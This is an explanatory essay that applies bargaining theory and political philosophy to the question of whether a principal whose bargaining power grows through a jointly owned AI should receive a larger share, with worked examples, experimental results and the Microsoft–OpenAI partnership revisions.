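# Whether Bargaining Power Gained from a Shared AI Should Enlarge a Principal's Share

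## The question and the bargaining terms it uses

Parties who build an AI system together must agree on how much it will serve each of them. If the system's work then makes one party stronger, that party may ask for better terms, and the others must decide whether its new strength justifies those terms. Most of the vocabulary for this question comes from bargaining theory, the branch of game theory that studies how people divide something they can produce only by agreeing. Whether a given division is fair is a question for moral and political philosophy.

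Suppose two firms, A and B, can together build an AI worth 100 a year, in millions of dollars. Alone, each could get 10. They build the AI and agree to split the proceeds 50/50. Three years later, the AI's work has raised what A could get alone to 40, while B could still get only 10, and A asks for new terms. The AI is still worth 100 a year, and B has kept its side of the deal. But a breakup would now cost A only 10 a year and B 40.

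### Principals, shares and fallbacks

A *principal* is a person, firm or state whose interests the shared AI serves. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), a mathematical paper on machines with more than one owner, gives examples ranging from a couple with a domestic robot to two nations that must decide whether to deploy an extremely powerful system together.

A principal's *share* is how much the AI serves that principal, and it has two parts. *Benefit* is what the principal receives, which is money in the example but could also be computing time or medical research. The figures in the example measure only benefit. *Say* is the principal's votes or other control over what the AI does. Either part can change without the other. A might ask for the casting vote on what the AI works on next without asking to change the split of the money. That could be a bigger concession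 than a larger share of the money, because a principal who picks the AI's tasks can pick ones that make that principal even stronger.

A principal's *fallback* is what it gets if the parties reach no agreement. At the outset, each firm's fallback was 10. Bargaining theorists call the fallback the disagreement point or the threat point. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls it the "status quo", which can mislead in a renegotiation, where the status quo is often a contract already in force. If A and B's contract runs until both consent to change it, each still gets 50 when talks fail, so A's ability to get 40 alone gives it no leverage. The 40 matters only if A can end the contract or the contract is about to expire. The example assumes that A can end it.

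Real fallbacks are rarely this simple. Critch expects parties who cannot agree to get separate machines, which may then compete with each other. A couple would have robots that work against each other, and two nations could enter an arms race that leaves each less time to make sure its system is safe.

The *surplus* is what agreement yields beyond the sum of the fallbacks. It was 100 − 20 = 80 when the firms first negotiated, and it is 100 − 50 = 50 now. The AI is as productive as before, but the surplus shrank because A's fallback improved.

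A principal's fallback is what it would get if the current talks failed. Its *no-interaction baseline* is what it would be getting if the parties had never worked together. In the first negotiation, both are 10. Three years later, A's fallback is 40. If A would still be getting 10 without the joint project, its baseline is 10, and the difference of 30 a year is the bargaining strength it gained from the shared AI. But the baseline is an estimate, and the parties can dispute it. A might have hired better engineers anyway and reached 15 without B's help, and B might have found another partner.

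### Nash's solution

Bargaining theory's best-known answer to how two parties will divide a surplus comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much each of two people should expect to get from the chance to make a deal. His solution is to choose, from all the agreements open to them, the one that maximises

(u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B)

Here u_A and u_B are what the agreement is worth to A and to B, and d_A and d_B are their fallbacks. Each bracket is one party's gain from agreeing. Nash set both parties' utilities to zero at the point of no cooperation, so the fallbacks do not appear in his formula. Baumann includes them in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis on how artificial agents can learn to cooperate, and this form is more useful when one of the fallbacks changes.

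Nash justified the product by laying down conditions that a solution should meet and showing that only the product meets them. The parties should not settle on an agreement if another one is better for both. If they would choose an agreement from a list, they should still choose it when other options are removed. If their situations are symmetrical, they should gain equally. Nash also held that the units of each person's utility are arbitrary, so rescaling them should not change the agreement.

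The proof starts by rescaling the two utilities so that the agreement with the largest product gives each party a gain of 1. No available agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could toss a suitably weighted coin between it and the first agreement, and some such gamble would have a product above 1, which is already the largest available. So all the available agreements fit inside a larger square that is symmetrical between the parties and has one edge along the line where gains add up to 2. If everything in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would require the parties to choose (1, 1). Cutting the square back to the real options removes only agreements they had not chosen, so they still choose (1, 1).

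With a payoff that divides freely, as money does, this becomes simple arithmetic. Call the surplus S. If A gains x over its fallback, B gains S − x, and the product x(S − x) is largest when x is half of S. Each party therefore gets its fallback plus half the surplus:

u_A = d_A + S/2 and u_B = d_B + S/2

This gives each of the two firms 10 + 40 = 50 at the start, the split they agreed. With A's new fallback of 40, the same calculation gives 65 to A and 35 to B.

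The equal division of the surplus depends on the parties having money to divide. In one of Nash's examples, two people, Bill and Jack, can only barter. In the best trade by his rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. The units are arbitrary, so Bill did not necessarily do better than Jack, and there is no common measure in which to halve the gain. Two owners of a shared AI will sometimes face the same problem. They can divide its revenue to the cent, but they may have no way to divide a decision on which their aims conflict.

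Nash also assumed that the bargainers are equally skilled and know each other's preferences, and that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Two firms in different markets might come close to meeting the last assumption. An arms race between two states violates it because each state's weapons make the other less safe, so a rise in A's fallback may lower B's.

Work on jointly owned AI has so far left the problem of fallbacks unsolved. Critch's main result describes how a machine must behave if no other policy would be better for both owners, but a machine that serves one owner and ignores the other can meet that condition. Critch therefore lists six problems that a satisfactory framework for negotiation would still have to solve. The first, which Critch ranks as the easiest, concerns the parties' fallbacks and is called "BATNA dominance" (a BATNA is a "best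 alternative to negotiated agreement"). An efficient policy can still leave one owner worse off than it would be with no deal. A harder problem is honesty, since an owner has a reason to exaggerate its fallback so that the other will offer better terms. None of the six concerns a fallback that the shared machine has itself changed.

### Where the new strength comes from

Nash's formula uses only the two fallbacks and the set of possible agreements, so it treats a fallback of 40 that A built up in an unrelated business the same as a fallback of 40 that A owes to the shared AI. Anyone who thinks the origin of A's 40 matters has to bring that fact in from outside the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice* reports a related complaint, which it traces to the economist John Roemer, that utility levels alone provide too little information to judge a distribution.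 For example, if two people cannot divide a prize, Nash's solution recommends a fifty-fifty lottery whether the prize is one dollar for either winner or one dollar for the first person and ten for the second.

A gain in bargaining power can have different origins, and sometimes the contract itself assigns it. Suppose A and B agreed that A would keep a copy of the AI's software after three years. Or suppose they agreed that each firm could use its half of the revenue as it liked, and A saved its half to pay for its own system. In either case, B signed the terms and could have asked for something in return.

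In other cases A gains skills or assets incidentally. Its engineers learn how to train and run such systems by working with this one every day. A also collects data about its customers that would be useful with any AI. The contract may not mention any of this, perhaps because neither firm foresaw it. B has lost nothing it owned, but it never agreed to A having this advantage.

B's growing dependence can strengthen A's bargaining position even if A gains nothing. Suppose B closes its own research group because the shared AI does the work better, and rebuilds its business around the AI's output. After three years, B could get only 2 a year alone, down from 10, while A could still get 10. Under the 50/50 split, B would now lose 48 a year from a breakup and A only 40, whereas at the start each would have lost 40. B's fallback has dropped below its no-interaction baseline, and B may have let that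 happen by relying on the joint project, as a good partner should. Any real dispute is likely to mix these sources of bargaining power, and an argument that settles one of them may not settle the others.

### Predicted, stable and fair terms

Three questions need separate answers: what terms the principals will reach, what terms are stable, and what terms are fair. Otherwise, it is easy to mistake what A can get for what A ought to get.

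Terms are stable if neither principal would do better by leaving. After three years, any split that gives A at least 40 and B at least 10 is stable, so A's share could be anything from 40 to 90. That range includes the old 50/50 split. A would prefer 65, but it would get only 40 by leaving. If A's fallback had risen to 60, the old split would not have been stable, and B would have had to offer more or lose the partnership. So in this example, the need to keep A in the partnership does not by itself justify giving A a larger share.

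If the firms bargain as Nash's formula describes, they will end at 65 and 35, but it is less certain that real bargainers do so. Sen (1987) argued in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* that fallbacks only partly explain how households divide work and goods between men and women. People also tend to get more when others see them as contributing more, whether or not they do. These perceptions can easily be wrong in a joint enterprise, where it may be unclear who is producing what. The same could happen with a shared AI, whose output no one can easily trace to one owner's money or the other's data.

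Sen accepts that a better fallback tends to bring a better bargain, and finds it entirely plausible that fear of a breakdown shapes the terms people reach, but denies that this makes the terms just. A bargainer might tell someone that they would be even worse off without a deal than both had thought, and so had better accept worse terms. Sen writes that this may ring true as a description of bargaining, but that it is "hardly overflowing with anything that can plausibly be called justice". A formula can predict a bargain well without giving any reason to think it fair. For the relation between the predictive and moral readings of Nash, Sen refers back to a 1970 book, since reissued in an enlarged edition as *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (2017).

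Nash's paper can be read both ways. Nash describes what rational bargainers can expect to gain, but also the agreements they might accept as "fair bargains". Sen thinks Nash intended the solution as a moral one, and adds that the economist Frederik Zeuthen had reached the same result in 1930 by describing how bargaining proceeds. In Zeuthen's procedure, the parties move from one proposal to another only if the gainer's percentage gain is larger than the loser's percentage loss. Reaching the same result in both ways does not show that the outcome is fair, because a description of how people give way under pressure may be accurate whether or not the pressure is fair.

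Sen's imagined speech is about a weaker party whose prospects have got worse, as B's do when it comes to depend on the AI. It fits the running example less well, because B could get 10 alone at the start and still can, and only A's position has changed. Someone could share Sen's discomfort about the first case and still think that in the second A, having become more capable, may fairly ask for more.

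Two views give opposite answers to A's request. On the *power-tracking view*, the principals should recalculate their shares from their current fallbacks, which here are 40 and 10. On the *neutralising view*, bargaining strength gained from the shared AI should not count in the new bargain, so the firms should start from 10 and 10.

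## How a stronger fallback becomes a larger share

Under Nash's solution, the split moves from 50/50 to 65/35 when A's fallback rises from 10 to 40. The joint proceeds are still 100 a year, so A's extra 15 comes from B.

Writing the surplus out makes the mechanism easier to see. With 100 to divide, S is 100 − d_A − d_B, so

u_A = d_A + (100 − d_A − d_B)/2 = (100 + d_A − d_B)/2

Each increase of 1 in A's fallback raises A's share by 0.5 and lowers B's by the same amount. Each decrease of 1 in B's fallback has the same effect. If B had closed its research group and could get nothing alone, the fallbacks would be 40 and 0, the surplus 60 and the split 70/30. The split depends only on the gap between the two fallbacks, so 40 and 10 lead to the same split as 30 and 0.

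### Other bargaining solutions

Two alternatives to Nash's solution that B might prefer also never leave a party worse off when its fallback rises and nothing else changes. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain from a deal, and the egalitarian solution gives all parties equal gains over their fallbacks. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, examined how the best-known solutions respond to such a rise, and Bossert (1994), in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, restates the result for all three.

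In the running example, all three solutions give exactly 65/35 because the firms can pass money to each other one for one. Either firm could gain at most the whole surplus of 50, so giving each the same fraction of its maximum gain means giving each the same amount. Nash's solution also splits a surplus of money equally.

The solutions can differ when the parties cannot pay each other. Suppose firms A and B share 100 hours of the AI's time, and an hour is worth 1 to A and 2 to B. If both fallbacks are 0, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give each firm 50 hours. The egalitarian solution gives A about 67 hours, because A needs that many to gain as much as B gains from 33. If A's fallback rises to 40, the first two solutions give A 70 hours and the egalitarian solution gives it 80. The egalitarian solution requires comparing A's utility with B's, which the Nash solution does not. But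 A gets more time than before under all three, so B cannot avoid the effect of A's stronger fallback by proposing a different standard solution and would have to argue for different fallbacks.

With three or more principals, a stronger fallback has less predictable effects on the others. Thomson also asked whether the party whose fallback rises is the only one to gain. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, another party sometimes gains too, so a rise in A's fallback could leave C better off and B worse off. The egalitarian solution rules this out, and Bossert proves that under it all the other parties lose the same amount. If the three can divide money freely, the problem does not arise under any of these solutions. Each principal gets its fallback plus a third of the surplus, so if A's fallback rises by 30, A gets 20 more and B and C each get 10 less.

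These results also assume that everyone must consent. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, modelled groups that decide by vote and may break up if they fail to agree. Under unanimity, a member's payoff rises with its fallback. Under any weaker voting rule, the payoff either falls as the fallback rises, or rises at first and then falls. According to a University of Nottingham summary, the others are likely to leave out a member with a high fallback because they would have to offer it more to win its vote. If three firms ran their AI by majority vote, B and C might make a deal without A because of A's fallback of 40.

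### Choosing a threat

So far the fallbacks have been treated as given. In 1953 Nash published a second model, in which each party first chooses a threat, meaning what it will do if the talks fail, and is bound to carry it out. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), a report on cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, reviews this model. The parties choose their threats to improve their bargaining positions, and the fallbacks are what would happen if both carried out their threats.

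Because only the gap between the fallbacks matters, a threat helps the side that makes it if it would hurt the other side more. Suppose B can commit to a lawsuit that would cost A 15 and B 5 if bargaining broke down. The fallbacks drop from 40 and 10 to 25 and 5, and the split moves from 65/35 to 60/40, so B gains 5 without filing the lawsuit. B has to commit in advance because, after a real breakdown, it would rather avoid losing 5 than sue. Treutlein also shows that bargaining from such threats can produce outcomes worse than a Nash equilibrium, in which each party does the best it can given what the others do.

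A party can also change its fallback without threatening anyone. Suppose A has the casting vote on what the AI works on, and can pick projects that would raise its own fallback from 40 to 50 but cut the joint proceeds from 100 to 92. If the firms then bargain by Nash's formula, A gets (92 + 50 − 10)/2 = 66 and B gets 26, so A gains 1 and B loses 9. A principal that expects a stronger fallback to increase its share therefore has a reason to choose projects that reduce the joint proceeds.

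### A payoff that requires leaving

All of this treats A's 40 as a fallback in Nash's sense. But A might get the 40 only by walking out for good, which would make it an *outside option*. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, object that economists have often naively used such payoffs as fallbacks in Nash's formula. They contrast this with an analysis of strategic bargaining, which predicts that an outside option doesn't affect the deal unless its owner would otherwise take it.

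The reasoning is that a fallback affects the split only if the threat to take it is credible. If the firms would otherwise split the proceeds 50/50, A would lose 10 by leaving for 40, so B can ignore that threat and the split stays at 50/50. If A could get 60 elsewhere, B would have to raise its offer, but only to 60, because A has no better alternative, and the split would become 60/40. Nash's formula with fallbacks of 60 and 10 would instead give 75/25.

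A model of the talks shows where each kind of payoff enters. The firms take turns making offers, as in a well-known model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Let A's share be x if B accepts A's offer, and y if A accepts B's. While there is no deal, the firms receive i_A and i_B a year. The number δ, slightly below 1, is the weight each firm puts on everything after the next round of waiting. Each offer is just good enough for the other side to accept:

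100 − x = (1 − δ)i_B + δ(100 − y)

y = (1 − δ)i_A + δx

The left side of the first equation is what B gets by accepting A's offer. The right side is what B gets by sitting through one round without a deal and then making its own offer, which A accepts. The second equation describes the same choice for A. Solving the two gives

x = (100 − i_B + δi_A)/(1 + δ)

As the rounds get shorter, δ approaches 1, and both x and y approach (100 + i_A − i_B)/2. This is Nash's formula again, but its fallbacks are the payoffs the firms receive *while they are still negotiating*.

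By contrast, an outside option only sets a minimum for A's share. When B makes an offer, A can accept it, wait or leave, so y must be at least as large as what A would get by leaving. If both firms receive nothing during the talks, y is close to 50 without an outside option. An outside option of 40 then has no effect, and one of 60 raises y to 60.

The principle assumes that firms leave the talks only by choice. If a regulator or a rival's bid could end the talks at any moment, each firm risks being left with what it can get alone. A would mind that risk less than B, and its 40 would again work like a fallback. The value of A's new strength therefore depends on how the talks could end as well as on the size of its payoff elsewhere.

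### Whom the AI serves while talks are stalled

If the payoffs during the talks set the split, the split depends heavily on what the shared AI does in the meantime. In the table below, A can always get 40 by leaving and B can always get 10, and only the arrangements during the stalemate differ.

| During the stalemate | A receives | B receives | Resulting split (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI stands idle and both firms wait | 0 | 0 | 50/50 |
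| The AI serves both on the old terms | 50 | 50 | 50/50 |
| Each firm works alone and can still come back | 40 | 10 | 65/35 |
| The AI serves only A | 60 | 0 | 80/20 |
| The AI serves only B | 0 | 60 | 40/60 |

In the second row, neither firm loses anything by waiting, so neither can use delay to get a concession. In the fourth, A can hold out comfortably while B receives nothing, perhaps because the servers are in A's building. A ends up with 80, although its prospects elsewhere are no better than in the first row. In the last row, the formula alone would give A 20, but A could get 40 by leaving, so B has to offer it 40.

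Having a say over the AI during a dispute therefore benefits a principal afterwards. If the AI obeys whichever principal holds the passwords when talks stall, that principal would have an advantage in the new bargain, even if the owners never meant the passwords to affect the split. The owners could prevent this with a clause in the original contract that keeps the AI working for everyone on the old terms until they agree on new ones.

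### How far bargains move in experiments

Binmore and colleagues tested the two predictions in an experiment. The outside-option prediction performed well compared with the conventional one, in which a bargainer's payoff elsewhere raises its share even when the bargainer would not leave to take it.

Later experiments measured how strongly people respond to fallbacks. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013), pairs of people divided a sum of money, and both people knew each other's fallbacks. The fallbacks varied randomly from 5% to 45% of the sum, and the pairs changed from round to round. Some pairs played a demand game, in which both people named the amount they wanted simultaneously and received only their fallbacks if the two amounts totaled more than the sum. Others could exchange proposals freely until time ran out.

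In theory, an extra £1 in a person's fallback should raise that person's share by 50p, and an extra £1 in the opponent's should lower it by 50p. Each effect was only about 20p in the demand game, or 40% of the prediction, and about 30p in free bargaining, or 60%. Anbarci and Feltovich show that risk aversion cannot explain the shortfall, but that a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs can. If A and B behaved like the free bargainers, A's new fallback would bring it about 9 more a year instead of 15, for a split of 59/41.

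Equal division seems to keep people from using a stronger fallback only when an equal split leaves neither side worse off than no deal. In a follow-up study, *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), 176 people at the University of Aberdeen bargained over £10. They first earned their fallbacks by turning strings of letters into numbers, at 15p a string, and one member of each pair got shorter strings than the other. In about a quarter of the pairs, one person's fallback was more than £5, so that person would have lost money by accepting an equal split.

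| Among pairs that agreed | Demand game | Free bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Response to fallbacks, both under half the total | 25% of prediction | 68% of prediction |
| Response to fallbacks, one over half the total | 72% of prediction | 87% of prediction |
| Equal splits, both fallbacks under half | 54% of agreements | 42% of agreements |
| Equal splits, one fallback over half | 5% of agreements | 8% of agreements |

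Chance could explain the gap between 87% and a full response. These results suggest that, for a shared AI, A's rise from 10 to 40 would shift the terms less than Nash's formula implies, and that a further rise past 50 would matter much more. The outside-option principle also puts the turning point at half the total, but it predicts no response below that point. The participants did respond there, especially when they could bargain freely, so their behaviour falls somewhere between the two theories.

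Strangers who trade offers through a computer for two minutes may press their advantage harder than long-standing partners would. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer in which people bargained face to face and signed a joint record of any agreement. Many pairs split the money equally, although one of the two could have had around 80% of it without a deal. Firms answer to shareholders and might be less generous than those pairs. They also rarely know each other's fallbacks, which the participants bargaining by computer could see on a screen.

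### Contracts that change only when someone would leave

In the models so far, each renegotiation is a new bargain. Partners who expect to work together for years might instead agree in advance how their terms will change if one partner's prospects do. Economists have studied such arrangements in *self-enforcing contracts*, which no court upholds and which each side keeps only while it does at least as well as it would by leaving. Two states that share an AI could easily be in this position.

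In Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall's 1988 model, a firm employs a risk-averse worker while the wage on the open market goes up and down, and either side can leave for the market at any time. Under the best contract they can sustain, the wage stays fixed until one side would be better off leaving. It then changes just enough to keep that side from leaving, and stays at the new level until the next time this happens. Narayana Kocherlakota reached a similar result in 1996 for people who pool uncertain incomes but cannot commit to the arrangement. Their shares stay the same until someone would otherwise quit, and then shift in that person's favour.

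The table applies this rule to A and B. B can always get 10 alone. The amount A can get alone rises for three periods and then drops, perhaps because a competitor has copied its technology.

| Period | A alone | A's share by Nash's formula | A's share if the firms bargain afresh and the payoff alone is an outside option | A's share under the smallest-change contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
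| 2 | 40 | 65 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 60 | 75 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 20 | 55 | 50 | 60 |

The last two columns match until A's prospects get worse. In fresh talks, B would then take back the extra 10. Under the contract, A keeps it, because the promise that the better terms would last helped persuade A to stay in period 3. B keeps that promise because breaking it would end the partnership and leave B with 10 instead of 40.

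The figures simplify the models by covering one period at a time. In the full versions, each side compares everything it expects from staying with everything it expects from leaving. A might then accept less than 60 in period 3 in return for good terms later, and a brief rise in its prospects would move its share less than a lasting one. The argument for steady terms also depends on at least one party disliking risk. If neither party minds swings in its income, they lose nothing by letting the shares move.

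### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have twice rewritten the terms of their AI partnership. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and its total investment has since passed $13 billion, according to Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and sold OpenAI's products through Azure, its cloud service.

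The first of the two agreements accompanied OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. OpenAI (2025) announced that October that Microsoft held about 27% of the new company after the conversion, worth roughly $135 billion. Microsoft would have held 32.5% if OpenAI's recent funding rounds had not brought in new investors and diluted its stake. Such dilution can happen without any renegotiation between the original partners.

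Several of the October terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the companies defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The second agreement, which OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, 2026, removed AGI from the revenue terms. *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, a Financial Times article reprinted in the Irish Times, gives the size of the payments Microsoft used to make to OpenAI.

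| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's ownership | About 27% | Microsoft keeps its stake |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, with exclusive rights until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell access | Software access to its models (the API) only through Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, though products normally appear on Azure first |
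| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of its revenue from selling access to ChatGPT on its own servers | None |

The April agreement changed who controls the sale of the technology and how the companies share revenue, but left the ownership stake unchanged. In the running example's terms, Microsoft gave up some say, and its benefit rose in some ways and fell in others. It lost exclusivity and accepted a cap on what OpenAI pays it, but it stopped paying OpenAI, and the payments it receives no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress.

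The October agreement had already changed what each company could do without the other. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. OpenAI could develop some products with third parties, and Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Under Nash's formula, these freedoms shift the next bargain only if they improve one company's fallback more than the other's. OpenAI also committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, which tied it more closely to Microsoft.

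The fallback in the April talks was the October contract, not a complete separation. Microsoft's licence already ran through 2032, so the contract would have stayed in force if the talks had failed. Neither company therefore had to accept terms that left it worse off than the contract did, and the April terms do contain something for each. But the fallback may have been in dispute. According to The Irish Times, the Financial Times had earlier reported that Microsoft was considering legal action over OpenAI's $50 billion arrangement with Amazon, as a possible breach of contract. If the companies disagreed about what the October contract allowed, they also disagreed about what each would have if the talks failed.

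The companies said publicly that they wanted the April changes for flexibility and predictability. They have not said what either would have done without a deal, so we cannot tell from the published terms whether the outcome followed Nash's formula, the outside-option principle or a smallest-change rule. There is also no good evidence of a third renegotiation. Malik wrote in July 2026 that the companies had revised their partnership "again", but the terms in that article are the April ones.

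Microsoft's income from the partnership has meanwhile grown. It was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, or about $6 billion a quarter, according to the company's annual filing, cited in Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026). That figure covers all commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share. By the end of October, Microsoft had reported $10 billion from these arrangements in a single quarter, nearly 11% of its revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Unlike A and B, who divide a fixed 100 so that one firm's better terms are always the other's loss, Microsoft gave up exclusive rights in a fast-growing business and was soon taking in more money from it than before.

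## The case for letting shares follow power

A can defend its request without claiming to deserve more than B. It can point out that the partnership lasts only as long as both firms want to stay, and that A now has less reason to stay. Philosophers who think justice itself rests on such facts defend a view called *justice as mutual advantage*, on which just terms are the ones that self-interested parties have reason to accept and keep. Applied to a shared AI, the argument runs:

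1. A principal will keep to terms only if they give it more than its fallback.
2. Terms that ignore fallbacks will sooner or later give some principal less than that, and will then break down.
3. Principles of justice are no use unless people can live by them.
4. So workable principles must reflect how much power each principal has.

The conclusion seems to support letting shares follow power, since where A's fallback came from makes no difference to A's willingness to leave. The argument also requires very little agreement between the parties, because two states that disagree about almost everything in ethics can still see that each would do better with a deal than without one.

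### When terms drift from the balance of power

The economist James Buchanan made a version of this argument for whole societies in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). In the chapter *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, he argues that people decide whether to respect rules they had no part in making by comparing what they have with what they could expect if everyone renegotiated. As the rules move away from these "renegotiation expectations", more people break them and enforcement costs more.

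In Buchanan's example, two people would end up with 10 and 2 units if they lived by force. They agree to disarm, and each gains 5, leaving them with 15 and 7. Years later, the richer one comes to believe they would now do equally well in a fight, with 6 units each. That person may then willingly accept a new division, say 13 and 9.

The poorer person already had 7 and could get only 6 by fighting, so they still had reason to keep the old terms. The richer one gives up 2 units to make the agreement more secure, because a partner who would lose only 1 unit by fighting might easily turn on it. Under Nash's formula, the richer person would have given up more, leaving each with 11.

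The same reasoning could lead B to offer A more than 50. Suppose B cannot see A's fallback and thinks it equally likely to be 25, 40 or 55, and A will leave without warning if it can do better alone. With a 50/50 split, B has a two-thirds chance of keeping its 50 and a one-third chance of dropping to 10, for an average of about 37. If B offers A slightly more than 55, B keeps almost 45 for certain. This is probably the best reason, on grounds of mutual advantage, for raising A's share before A would actually leave. But the size of the raise depends on how uncertain B is. If B knows that A's fallback is 40 and will stay there, B has no such reason to offer more than 50.

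Buchanan also distinguishes skills from property, because a skill stays with its owner if order breaks down, while a property claim may be worth little without someone to enforce it. By this reasoning, what A's engineers have learned gives A more secure leverage than a software licence that B could dispute.

None of this lets A impose new terms. Buchanan holds that basic rights can change only by agreement, and that any change must start from the arrangement in force. Buchanan also deliberately leaves justice out of the analysis, and remarks that people who change the rules out of self-interest may call it justice. So the theory helps predict when partners will reopen their terms, but Buchanan doesn't offer it as proof that the new terms are fairer.

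### Fairness as a choice among stable terms

Ken Binmore, one of the economists who tested the outside-option principle, connects power to fairness more directly. Binmore's *Natural Justice* (2005) explains fairness as a product of evolution, and *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006) summarises the theory. The theory begins with a result called the folk theorem. If two people expect to deal with each other indefinitely and care enough about the future, they can sustain any division that both prefer to not cooperating, because each can punish the other for cheating. Many divisions are therefore stable, and Binmore thinks norms of fairness evolved to pick one.

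The norm has a simple form. Let g_A and g_B be the parties' gains over their starting point, and w_A and w_B how much worth the society attributes to each. A division is fair when

g_A / w_A = g_B / w_B

Binmore predicts that these judgements of worth will shift over time until the fair division matches Nash's. In the earlier example, where an hour of the AI's time was worth twice as much to B as to A, treating the firms as equally worthy would give A about 67 of the 100 hours, but Nash's solution gives each firm 50. On Binmore's theory, people would gradually come to treat B as twice as worthy as A, and 50 hours each would then seem fair. When the firms divide money, treating them as equally worthy gives Nash's split from the outset.

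Binmore (2007) writes in *The Origins of Fair Play* that fairness evolved "as a means of balancing power", not as a replacement for it. The theory starts from the arrangement people currently live under, so it supports A less than it first seems to. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, argues that bargainers who cannot bind themselves in advance should measure their gains against what they receive during the talks. So if the AI keeps serving both firms on the old terms until they agree, A gains nothing from its new strength.

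The 1988 paper also contains an argument about how to prevent renegotiation. Workers and managers agree to give up their entrenched practices step by step, which changes what each side would have without a deal if talks reopened halfway. The agreement holds only if bargaining again at any point would lead to the same final terms. Under Nash's solution, this means the two sides' no-deal positions must move in a straight line from where they began to where they want to finish. If A and B start with 10 each and are aiming for 50 each, their no-deal positions must rise equally. When both have reached 25, a new bargain still gives each of them 50, but if A has 40 and B has 10, it gives A 65 and B 35. Partners who expect shares to follow power therefore have a good reason to stop the AI from strengthening only one of them, perhaps by training B's engineers alongside A's.

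It is harder to say whether Binmore's theory could show that A *ought* to get more. Widerquist (2009), in *Review of Ken Binmore, Natural Justice*, notes that Binmore equates justice with a working social contract, and on that definition any terms that survive have some claim to be just. But Binmore agrees with critics that Nash's solution "has no merit as an ethical concept" and uses it only to predict what self-interested bargainers will do. In his lecture, he likewise describes how fairness norms work without claiming moral authority for them. A could therefore cite the theory as evidence that B will eventually get used to a 65/35 split, but not as a reason why B should get used to it.

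### A floor under the weaker party

If power alone set the terms, a party with a very weak fallback might end up with too little to live on. In *The (Stabilized) Nash Bargaining Solution as a Principle of Distributive Justice* (2010), the philosopher Michael Moehler tries to rule this out by appealing only to self-interest. He grants that Nash's solution fails both to keep cooperation stable and to match our moral intuitions about distribution, and he tries to fix the first problem. He proposes meeting everyone's basic needs first and dividing the rest according to bargaining power. He reasons that people who don't have enough to live on will try to take it by force.

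Moehler's *Minimal Morality* (2018) restricts this principle to conflicts in which the parties are prepared to use violence and share no conventions or moral ideals that could settle the matter. That might describe two hostile states, but not two firms with a contract, a court and ordinary business norms. For parties who do share moral ideals, Moehler allows more demanding principles. The theory therefore does little to support A against B, even if its account of bargaining is right.

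In *Morals From Rationality Alone?* (2020), the philosopher J.P. Messina and the political scientist David Wiens turned the principle into a formula. They first take enough out of the joint proceeds to bring the weaker party up to the floor, then divide the remainder by Nash's solution, with the floor as that party's fallback. The table treats the firms as if they had basic needs and applies the formula to the running example, in which A's fallback is 40 and B's is 10.

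| Floor | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 35 |
| 20 | 55 | 45 |
| 35 | 40 | 60 |
| 40 | 35 | 65 |

With a floor of 20, A gets 10 less than under plain Nash bargaining. But plain bargaining would already give B 35, well above the floor, so B would have no desperate need that might lead to violence, and A would have no selfish reason to give up the 10. With a floor of 40, B's 35 would be too little. But A would then get 35 under the principle, less than the 40 it can get alone, so A would rather let the deal collapse.

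Messina and Wiens prove that whenever plain Nash bargaining leaves the weaker party below the floor, the stronger party does better by fighting than by accepting Moehler's division. Moehler could reply that helping B now will increase the joint proceeds later, but that adds an assumption about the case. Someone who wants a floor under B should probably defend it on moral grounds.

### At least 40, but why more than 50?

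The old 50/50 split still gives each firm more than its fallback, so the first three steps of the argument from mutual advantage give no reason to replace it. The fourth step follows only if "reflect" means that no principal may get less than its fallback. A needs the word to mean that a principal's share must rise whenever its fallback does, but nothing in the first three steps supports that.

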